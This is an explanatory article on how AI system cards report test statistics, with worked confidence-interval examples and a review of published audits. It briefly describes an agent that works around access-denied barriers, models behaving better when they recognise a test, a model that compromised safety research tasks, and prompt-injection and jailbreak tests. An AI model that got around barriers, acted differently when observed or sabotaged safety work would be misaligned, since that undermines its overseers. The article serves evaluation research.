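# Statistical reporting in the system cards of frontier AI models

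## What the numbers in a system card estimate

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time of its release, the card can run past a hundred pages. It gives results, mostly as percentages, on questions such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, how well it resists users who try to trick it into giving harmful answers, and whether it oversteps its instructions when working on its own.

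OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish system cards, though in May 2025 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of Google and OpenAI for cards that came late or not at all. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, the day it released the model. A card also includes the developer's own assessment of risk. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that alignment failures will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

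Outsiders depend heavily on the cards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that developers share many additional details with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Everyone else has to work from the public document. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for controlled trials of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) cites two pages of a system card as evidence for Anthropic and lists "None" for the other six companies. Independent analysts work through new cards section by section, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* within days of Anthropic's November release. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the biology results for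 Claude Opus 4 supported Anthropic's decision to switch on stricter safeguards.

### From a task to a percentage

This section uses the Respecting Warnings test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as its example. OpenAI built simulated office tasks in which the model has just run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. The test records whether the model then stops or looks for a way around it. Each task is an *item*, the general term for one question, prompt or task in a test. Each attempt by the model at an item is a *run*. Developers also call a run a *rollout* when the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with tools.

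A person, a program or a second language model then grades each run by reading it and giving it a label. Epoch AI warns that changing the grading model can shift a benchmark score noticeably. In Respecting Warnings, a run counts as a failure if the model saw the barrier and tried to finish the task by other means. The number of failures is the *event count*, the total number of runs is the *sample size*, and the published rate is the event count divided by the sample size. OpenAI reports a rate of 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for GPT-6 Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most thinking before an answer.

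That 19% is a *point estimate*, a single figure with no measure of uncertainty. The paragraph that reports it does not give the number of tasks or rollouts, so the figure is arithmetically consistent with both 190 failures in 1,000 runs and 3 in 16.

*evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for comparing test results, describes a language-model evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy measurement of an underlying quantity. Here that quantity is the failure rate GPT-6 Astra would show over infinitely many runs on infinitely many tasks of this type. A regulator usually wants a quantity further removed from the score, which is how often the model will push past a barrier in a real office with the product's safeguards switched on.

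### Three sources of error

The choice of items is one reason the 19% may be inaccurate. Another team writing tasks to the same brief would have produced a different set and a higher or lower percentage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. In practice, developers hardly ever draw items at random. They write or pick them, often for difficulty. But the assumption makes it possible to estimate the error due to the choice of items, and without some such assumption a score applies only to the items in the test.

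Scores also depend on chance in the model's answers. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.45 on a set of "creative biology" questions. The score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question.

Miller shows that the variance of the average score (a measure of spread, equal to the square of the standard error defined below) is the variance in difficulty between items plus the average variance of the answers to a single item, all divided by the number of items. In his illustration, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the model answers each question once. Randomness in the answers then accounts for two-thirds of the total variance.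 Running each item repeatedly reduces that part but doesn't change the part due to differences in difficulty.

The remaining error, which is not due to chance, arises when the test differs from real use. Batalis, a biochemist writing with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that safety tests resemble laboratory experiments, which rarely measure directly what the researcher cares about. For example, naming the capital of Laos from memory is a different task from picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*). The format of a test can also hide a change between models. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required every correct option and no wrong one, o3 scored 44%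 and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI warns several times in the GPT-6 Astra card that it deliberately chose hard cases and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It adds that the Respecting Warnings evaluation covers mostly low-stakes situations and ran without system-level controls, many of which would plausibly have stopped the model. All this suggests that 19% is too high as a forecast for ordinary use. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which would lower the measured rate. OpenAI lists such awareness among the limits of its alignment results.

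A model's configuration can greatly change its test results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant with the system-level biology filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. An updated variant from OpenAI refused every such request, as did all the variants with production safeguards. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which variant was tested.

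Grading mistakes do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Inconsistent grading adds noise, much as chance in the answers does, but a grader who consistently grades too high or too low shifts the score, and more runs will not reveal the error.

An ordinary confidence interval, the "plus or minus" that some cards print beside a score, accounts for at most the uncertainty from the choice of test items and the randomness in the model's answers. It is calculated from the spread of scores within the test, and those scores contain no information about uses the developer never tried. A bigger test narrows the interval but does not reduce the difference between the rate on the test and the rate in real use.

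### The standard error and two intervals

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition of the test would give. For a rate it takes three steps. Score each run 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the true rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

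SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true rate is unknown, so the analyst uses the observed rate instead. The resulting standard error is largest when the observed rate is 50%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it requires four times as many runs.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The simple version, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Epoch AI tested one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions, with different prompts and temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of words is). The average score varied between 74% and 80%, and Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a score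 of 77% from one pass through the 198 questions a margin of about 6 points either way.

With few runs, or with rates near 0% or 100%, the simple interval becomes unreliable and can even extend below zero. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by turning the question around. It goes through every candidate for the true rate and keeps those for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, computing the standard error from the candidate and not from the observed score. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the ends of the range are:

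[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The two readings of OpenAI's 19% give intervals of different widths. If it stood for 190 failures in 1,000 independent runs, the Wilson interval would be 17% to 22%. If it stood for 3 failures in 16, the interval would be 7% to 43%.

The choice of formula can also matter when a result is near a threshold. The Claude Opus 4 card includes a programming task in which the model has to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic wanted to rule out the ability to do software jobs that take two to eight hours, and set the threshold at success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 32.6%. The simple interval runs from 19% to 46%, which includes the threshold, while the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 47%, just above it. Anthropic used the point estimate and treated the threshold as crossed, which is the cautious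 reading. All 46 trials used the same task, so both intervals describe only the chance variation in the model's attempts at that task and not its performance on other jobs of two to eight hours.

Both formulas also assume that the results are independent. When they are not, as with several questions about the same passage, the true error is larger. In one of Miller's examples, it is about three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a range labelled "95%" would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

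### A test with 33 questions

The same Opus 4 card reports a test of 33 questions on biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. Outside experts graded the answers against a rubric for each question. Anthropic compared the model with people who had taken part in an experiment in the summer of 2024, including experts with doctorates in the field. To reach Anthropic's threshold, the model had to match or exceed the experts on more than 80% of the questions (at least 27 of 33). Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17. The test is private and, as Reed and colleagues observe, the card has no sample question, so readers cannot tell whether the questions require factual knowledge or planning.

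Seventeen of 33 is 51.5%. The standard error is the square root of 0.515 × 0.485 / 33, or 8.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 17 points. The simple interval goes from 34% to 69%, and the Wilson interval from 35% to 68%. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 questions, which is a lot for experts to grade by hand.

The interval is wide, but Anthropic's main conclusion, that the result is "well below the threshold of concern", still holds because the upper end of either range is more than ten points below 80%. Anthropic also describes the score of 17 as slightly lower than the 18 that two earlier models scored. That difference is one question in 33, or 3 points, which is far inside the margin of error and too small to show a decline.

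The 17 points also leave out several sources of error. The experts' performance is an estimate from a sample of people, but the calculation treats it as exact. Anthropic says that human grading made the scores unreliable. Using a model's answers to questions about weapons to judge whether it could help someone build one introduces the third kind of error, which the formula does not cover.

For any reported figure, an analyst has to establish what the developer counted, how many items and runs the figure rests on, how often the event occurred, which settings the model ran under, and how uncertain the result is. Most of this is on the checklist of STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For the Deloitte test, the description gives the event count and the number of questions, but not the number of runs per question or the temperature. Its text also gives no interval,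 so the reader has to calculate the uncertainty of 17 points. It is also not entirely clear what Anthropic counted, because the threshold refers to questions on which the model *matched or exceeded* the experts, while the result refers to questions it answered *better* than they did. The wording may just be loose. If it is exact, ties count towards the threshold but not the score, and including ten ties would have raised the score from 17 to 27.

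## How often published audits find the basic statistics

The Deloitte test is one result in one card, and its gaps may be unusual. Several groups have checked larger sets of model reports against lists of the information readers need. The lists differ considerably, and most cover sample sizes, runs, uncertainty and sampling settings only briefly. STREAM is the most specific on all four.

### What earns credit under STREAM

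In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and had five people test a late draft on two real model reports. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and further requirements for the full point. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer that uses a public benchmark and leaves out the number of questions gets no credit for it, even though the number is in the benchmark's own paper.

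One criterion covers both uncertainty and the number of runs. A developer gets half a point for reporting a measure of uncertainty with the score, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its level. For the full point, it must also state how many runs per model the figures are based on, and give the uncertainty in the text, in a table or on a clearly labelled graph. A developer that reports the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets no points.

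McCaslin and colleagues give an example of reporting that would receive the full point, in which an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a benchmark, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In a neighbouring example they give the standard deviation of that score as 8.2 points. If this is the spread between runs, that variation alone would produce an interval of about 5.1 points either way (1.96 × 8.2/√10), close to the 5.2 in the example. Such an interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but it would still receive the full point because STREAM lets the evaluator choose the measure of uncertainty. Even when a card complies, then, the reader has to find out which kind of variation its intervals cover.

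The criterion on sample size is easier to meet. A developer that used the whole test earns the full point by stating how many different items the model was given. A developer that used only part of the test must also state the original number of items and explain how it chose the subset, since choosing unusually hard items changes what a score means. STREAM has no separate criterion for the event count. A success percentage is enough, and a reader can usually calculate the count from it when the model attempted each item once.

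Sampling settings come under *elicitation*, the steps an evaluator takes to bring out the most a model can do. Half a point requires a list of methods: how the evaluator prompted the model, whether the evaluator kept the best of several answers, which tools the model had, and what scaffolding (software that guides a model through a long task) it used. Only the full point requires the temperature and the limits on tokens or time, so a card can get half a point without giving any numerical settings.

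McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply with STREAM even if its evaluations are badly flawed, provided it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. A high STREAM score therefore doesn't show that a test is good. The standard also covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it excludes many of the percentages that matter most to a regulator, including refusal rates, attack success rates and results from tests like Respecting Warnings.

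### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published the main application of STREAM to real reports, a comparison of OpenAI's report on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). All three came out before STREAM, so no developer could have written to the standard.

For most tests, two analysts rated each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so they were well placed to apply it as intended. However, nobody outside the project has tested whether others would reach the same ratings, and the authors accept that reasonable observers could disagree with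 some of the ratings.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned at least partial credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned the full point. (The total is 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.) These totals overstate the industry's performance because they count the best rating that any test in any report received. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented example in the paper, a test on laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19.

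The developers ranked differently on reporting uncertainty. All three reported results from some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals. However, Google left out human experts' scores on that test, which the other two included. A developer's total score on a checklist is therefore a poor guide to whether it reports uncertainty.

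One report in three is weak evidence of how often developers gave intervals in spring 2025. Even if Reed and colleagues had drawn the three reports at random from a large pool, the 95% Wilson interval for 1 out of 3 would run from 6% to 79%. They instead picked reports that were among the most detailed of the time, and they note that some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little on biology and chemistry to compare. The comparison therefore probably overstates the rate, if anything. It also concerns a single test. Files that accompany the paper give the ratings for every test and criterion, but the main text does not add up how many tests met the criterion on uncertainty and runs.

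Sampling settings were reported less well. Reed and colleagues list full elicitation details among the seven criteria that no report met. The other 16 criteria make up the rest of the 23, so it seems that no test earned even the half point for elicitation details. They suggest that developers might withhold these details because they could help attackers or be commercially valuable, and recommend that developers with such concerns show everything to an independent body that can vouch for it publicly. Neither reason applies to the number of questions in a public benchmark. Reed and colleagues give that number as an example of what developers could easily add from the benchmark's own paper, so at least some of the published percentages evidently lacked a denominator.

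### Harm rates with exact counts

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a later review, covers safety behaviour as well as knowledge of biology. Its main subject is how much evidence a test can provide when it finds no harmful output. To support a proposed reporting template, Kaur examined nine public documents: two from OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-4o), three from Anthropic (Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4), two from Google (Gemini and Gemini 1.5) and two from Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3). Across the nine, only one *endpoint*, or measured outcome, had both an exact event count and an exact sample size for a rate of harmful behaviour. No document reported the dependence structure, meaning how closely results resemble each other across related prompts or repeated runs of one prompt.

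Kaur's discussion of the 2023 card for Claude 2 shows why both parts matter. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and found four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, and Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was worse than the refusal, there could have been 4 to 20 such responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Anthropic noted that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Failures were therefore clustered by prompt, so the 1,640 responses carried less information than responses to 1,640 separate prompts would have.

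Kaur does not say how many endpoints the nine documents contain, so it is unclear how damning the finding of "one endpoint" is. It is an event count without a sample size, and one out of ten would be a different result from one out of 300. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish a fuller audit separately.

Kaur's finding is also limited to harm rates. The nine documents include the Claude 4 card, which gives the exact counts quoted in the previous section (15 of 46 trials and 17 of 33 questions), but those are capability results, which Kaur did not count. It is plausible that developers give exact counts more readily for small, costly capability tests than for large automated safety tests, but nobody has compared the two systematically. Kaur's paper dates from July 2026, but the most recent of its nine documents is from May 2025.

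### Claims that an outsider could verify

Other auditors judge whether someone outside the company could verify each claim. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using a six-field rubric. An outsider could directly verify 21% of the claims from the information released with them. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully specified the test protocol, or outsiders lacked access to something needed for the check. The abstract does not give the number of failures from each cause.

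Chaudhury's 21% is presumably 13 of 61 claims. The Wilson interval for that proportion is 13% to 33%, and even that range assumes the claims are independent, although each document contributes nearly four on average. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, which fits its size. It covers 12 developers, more than Reed and colleagues or Kaur cover.

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper at the same conference, covers a larger sample of 412 claims. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project begun at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. For safety claims the figures were worse, at 26.3% and 28.1%. The paper gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the 38.1%, which is almost exactly what the simple formula gives for 412 independent claims.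 But the claims came from only 92 documents, and they are not independent if careful developers tend to support all their claims and careless ones none, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A more basic problem with applying these results to frontier system cards is that a typical Hugging Face model card is much shorter and often describes a much smaller model.

The 21% and 26.3% figures measure verifiability, which is different from how often developers report the basic statistics. For the Deloitte test, Anthropic gave an exact event count and sample size, but no outsider can verify the result because the questions are private. Conversely, a developer could publish a score on a public benchmark with full settings and no interval, and anyone with the budget could rerun it. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives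 the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants (rewordings meant to get around its refusals), with the set of jailbreaks withheld and the grading rubric missing. A confidence interval on the 99% would not help anyone check the claim without access to that material. The example illustrates a typical gap and is not part of a count.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied in depth Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or on configurations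 that the public interface does not offer. The centre found similar practices at the other companies. It credits Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data, but found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about the leaks.

Simula's summary gives no count of the affected results, only "several", so the review adds little on frequency. It highlights a finding in the card by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers think Anthropic placed such setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. The summary gives this ratio without the counts, which matter a lot here because 7 events against 1, in a hundred runs each, would be much weaker evidence than 70 against 10.

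Anthropic issued corrections to the same card on 11 June, two days after publication. One concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The card had first stated that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort, but it had done best at "high". An auditor who checked only whether the card gave an effort level would have passed both versions.

### Large samples with other yardsticks

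Two other projects have larger samples but measure something else. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports released between October 2023 and February 2025, some from developers and others from outside testers such as METR and the British and American government institutes. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 on nine components, including its limitations, the identity of the testers, their access to the model and the test procedure. The average score was 0.86. Every report described its procedure at least minimally, and three did so comprehensively. None of the nine scores is for sample size or uncertainty, and the paper refers to other guidance for the technical details of a procedure, so the audit cannot show how often reports include those statistics.

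Its average scores for four Google documents from 2024 ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 on the same scale. If reporting varies that much within a company in a single year, a study with one report per company, like that of Reed and colleagues, may include a report that is better or worse than is typical for its developer.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest sample, a database of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper groups these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and checks each one for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, this is the temperature and the maximum answer length in tokens. For agent tests, it also includes information such as the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one item was missing in 96.5% of combinations. The temperature was missing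 in 93.9%, and the token limit in 95.6%.

Developers appeared to report fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. The database held results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe a database compiled from testing software logs, leaderboards and public contributions. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty because nobody captured the information. A blank temperature field, for example, may mean that the developer never published the temperature, or that it did and nobody copied it into the database. Testing software records settings automatically, which could account for some of the outsiders' advantage. The 96.5% figure is good evidence that someone comparing published scores will usually lack the settings, but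 much weaker evidence about what system cards contain.

Their other headline figure has even less to do with the basic statistics. The median benchmark's documentation covered three of 28 fields (10.7%) on a list that includes the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The researchers also looked at 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. They concede that a fixed threshold ignores sampling variance. On a test with a couple of hundred questions, chance alone will sometimes produce a gap that large, and without sample sizes and run counts nobody can tell how many of the 94 gaps are due to chance.

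### The overall frequency is unknown

No one appears to have published a count of how many results in the current system cards of all frontier developers come with a sample size, a number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the sampling settings. The most recent audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), compares the latest cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on five indicators of how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three companies now publish such results, though Anthropic defines the measures in its own way, which makes comparison harder. The audit covers which measures the companies publish but does not count the statistics reported with them.

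| Audit | Sample | Date of the documents | What the auditors scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | 3 reports, chemistry and biology benchmarks only | April to June 2025 | 23 STREAM criteria, including items, runs, uncertainty and settings |
| Kaur | 9 reports from 4 developers | 2023 to May 2025 | Exact counts for harm rates; dependence between results |
| Chaudhury | 61 claims from 12 developers | Audit published 2026 | Whether an outsider can verify the claim |
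| Mahule | 412 claims from 92 model cards and benchmark reports | Audit published 2026 | How well the document supports the claim |
| Simula | 1 Anthropic card, with others for comparison | June 2026 | Transparency and verifiability, in prose |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports | October 2023 to February 2025 | Nine components of context and method |
| Reuel and colleagues | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | Database as of 2026 | Temperature, token limit and agent settings; 28 documentation fields |

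Only two audits, one by Reed and colleagues and one by Kaur, looked directly for intervals or event counts, and both found them to be rare. Neither covers a document later than June 2025. Cards published since then include Anthropic's for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so as evidence of current practice the two studies are several model generations old.

It is unclear whether reporting has improved or worsened over time. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports have become more detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside assessments of AI companies, cites analyses that found a decline in reporting quality, and adds that system cards frequently mention outside testers with little detail about their methods. Both could be right, since a company can report more about its own biology tests and less about those run by others. Neither statement is based on a count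 of how often reports gave sample sizes or intervals over time.

Anyone taking a census would first have to choose whether to count cards or results. If a card gives intervals for ten of its 200 percentages, the developer reports uncertainty by the first count, but only 5% of the time by the second. The second figure is usually more useful to a regulator, ideally with extra weight on the results that the developer cites when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The census would also need many cards. Teams tend to report everything in a card in much the same way, so 400 results from ten cards would reveal far less about the industry than 400 independent results would.

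## What the latest system cards disclose, result by result

It is easier to establish how much the statistics vary within a single card. The table below lists ten tests from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026. In its November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra.

Nine of the ten tests are OpenAI's own evaluations from the card's chapters on model safety and robustness, taken in the card's order regardless of score. The tenth is Respecting Warnings, from the alignment chapter. This sample leaves out the chapters on biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and monitorability (how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour), and it cannot be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok.

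In the *indirect prompt injection* test, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. The instruction hierarchy test covers a user's direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer.

The text around these ten results gives no event counts or sample sizes, so the table has no columns for them. "Not visible" means the text omits a detail that the card's own table or chart may contain.

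| Test | GPT-6 Astra's rate | Runs per item | Uncertainty | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests | Not visible | Not visible | "Some variation", without a size | No system-level safeguards |
| Conversations with hidden signs of self-harm or violence | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | With and without a safeguard that carries warning signs across conversations |
| Users under 18 | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Protections for minors switched on |
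| Harmful requests to agents | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Harmful requests with images | Not visible | Not visible | One decline "not statistically significant" | Not visible |
| Static jailbreaks | Not visible | Not visible | 95% intervals | No production safeguards |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Not visible | Varies, as the attacker's budget | Not visible | No production safeguards |
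| Indirect prompt injection | 99.79% | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Instruction hierarchy | 99.99% | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Respecting Warnings | 19% (failures) | Not visible | Not visible | Maximum reasoning effort, no system-level controls |

OpenAI discloses more about safeguards than about statistics. Its text states which protections were on or off for six of the ten tests. The only sampling setting it gives is the reasoning effort for Respecting Warnings. The three rates in the text, which journalists and officials are most likely to quote, are given without uncertainty intervals.

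### Working back from an interval to a sample size

The static jailbreak test is the best documented of the ten. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI models, including its automated attacker GPT-Red. The card's table gives the share of attacks each model refused, with a 95% interval in brackets.

An interval is useful even when the number of prompts is missing, because a reader can estimate that number from it. If p is the rate and h is half the width of the interval, the simple formula for a confidence interval rearranges to:

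n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96 / h)²

For a hypothetical refusal rate of 90% with an interval from 87% to 93%, the half-width h is 0.03 and the implied sample size n is about 384. If the developer widened the interval because some prompts resemble each other, n is the number of *independent* prompts that would carry the same information, which is usually what an analyst wants to know. The shortcut doesn't work near 100%, where a good interval is asymmetric, so the analyst has to try different values of n in the Wilson formula until one reproduces the reported interval.

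Half the prompts in each static evaluation came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned to resist only familiar attacks, but a combined rate can hide a difference between the two halves. An overall 95% could mean 95% on both halves, or 99% on the familiar half and 91% on the other.

The intervals also don't correct for how OpenAI chose the prompts. It instructed the attackers to jailbreak past GPT models, and it says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would probably score better than its predecessors on such a test. GPT-6 Astra may well be much more robust, as OpenAI believes, but its lead on these prompts probably exaggerates the improvement.

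In the multi-turn test, the attackers can read the model's replies and change their approach. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and reports the success rate for different values of n. The number of attempts is missing from most of the other results. The text does not give the number of separate harmful requests that the attackers pursued, so the uncertainty in these success rates is unknown.

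### Percentages to two decimals

The text reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, where the earlier figure is evidently GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.99% on the instruction hierarchy test. A percentage can be calculated to two decimals from a test of any size, so the decimals don't show that the measurements are precise.

The decimals set a lower limit on the sample size, because small samples can produce only certain percentages. For example, the smallest test that gives 96.23% after rounding has 53 attacks, of which the model resists 51. The table below shows this minimum for all three rates, with the Wilson interval for the *failure* rate if the test were that small. The last column shows how many independent attacks would reduce the 95% margin of error to 0.005 percentage points, which would make the second decimal fairly reliable.

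| Published success rate | Fewest attacks that could give it | Failures among them | 95% interval for the failure rate | Attacks needed for a reliable second decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 53 | 2 | 1.0% to 12.8% | About 56 million |
| 99.79% | 466 | 1 | 0.04% to 1.2% | About 3.2 million |
| 99.99% | 6,667 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.085% | About 150,000 |

OpenAI presumably ran both models on the same injection attacks. If so, there were at least 477 attacks, the smallest number that yields both 96.23% and 99.79%, with 18 successes against the older model and one against GPT-6 Astra. The real number is probably much larger, since software generates the attacks. If there were 100,000 attacks and 210 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, the confidence interval for its failure rate would be 0.18% to 0.24%. The second decimal would still be uncertain, though that would rarely matter.

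These minimums assume that every query received the same number of attacks. OpenAI averages its injection rate "per defender query", and if some queries received many more attacks than others, that average can look precise even when the test was small. Suppose a test had 82 queries, with 81 of them attacked once and the last one attacked 82 times. If only one attack succeeded, and it was on the last query, the average defense rate would be 99.99% from just 163 attacks. This example is extreme, but a reader cannot rule out milder imbalances without knowing how the attacks were distributed.

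High success rates are also easier to compare as failure rates. The rise from 96.23% to 99.79% means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly a factor of 18. A score of 99.79% means about 21 times as many failures as a score of 99.99%, though the two differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy test saturated, meaning that recent models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for the same reason. When a test is close to saturation, an analyst learns more from the few remaining failures than from another decimal place in the score, so a developer should at least publish the number of failures.

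### How the card describes better and worse scores

On harmful requests that combine text and images, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that the decline on hate "is not statistically significant". It does not name the test or the significance level, or say in the text whether the improvements were significant.

A decline that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially in a small test, so how reassuring the result is depends on the sample size. If each model had answered 100 prompts about hate, a fall from 98% safe answers to 92% would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level under the standard comparison of two proportions, even though the rate of unsafe answers would have quadrupled from 2% to 8%. With 10,000 prompts per model, any decline that missed significance would be tiny.

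The card makes the general claim that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better "across all safety evaluations". If that includes the image tests, the claim has the same weakness, because Astra scored lower than Sol on hate. OpenAI can call the two models on par on that test only by treating the decline as noise.

Improvements reported without intervals can still be informative. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for users under 18. If the two models were equally good and the categories independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 64. That is reasonable evidence of some improvement, though not of its size. The categories probably aren't fully independent, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

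OpenAI reports a *Pareto improvement*, here meaning that the model handles harmful requests more safely and is also more helpful with legitimate ones. With only two measures, an equally good model would score better on both about a quarter of the time by chance, so readers need the intervals on both axes of the chart to know whether the claim holds.

### Which version the developer tested

The developers differ noticeably in how clearly they identify the version of the model behind a result.

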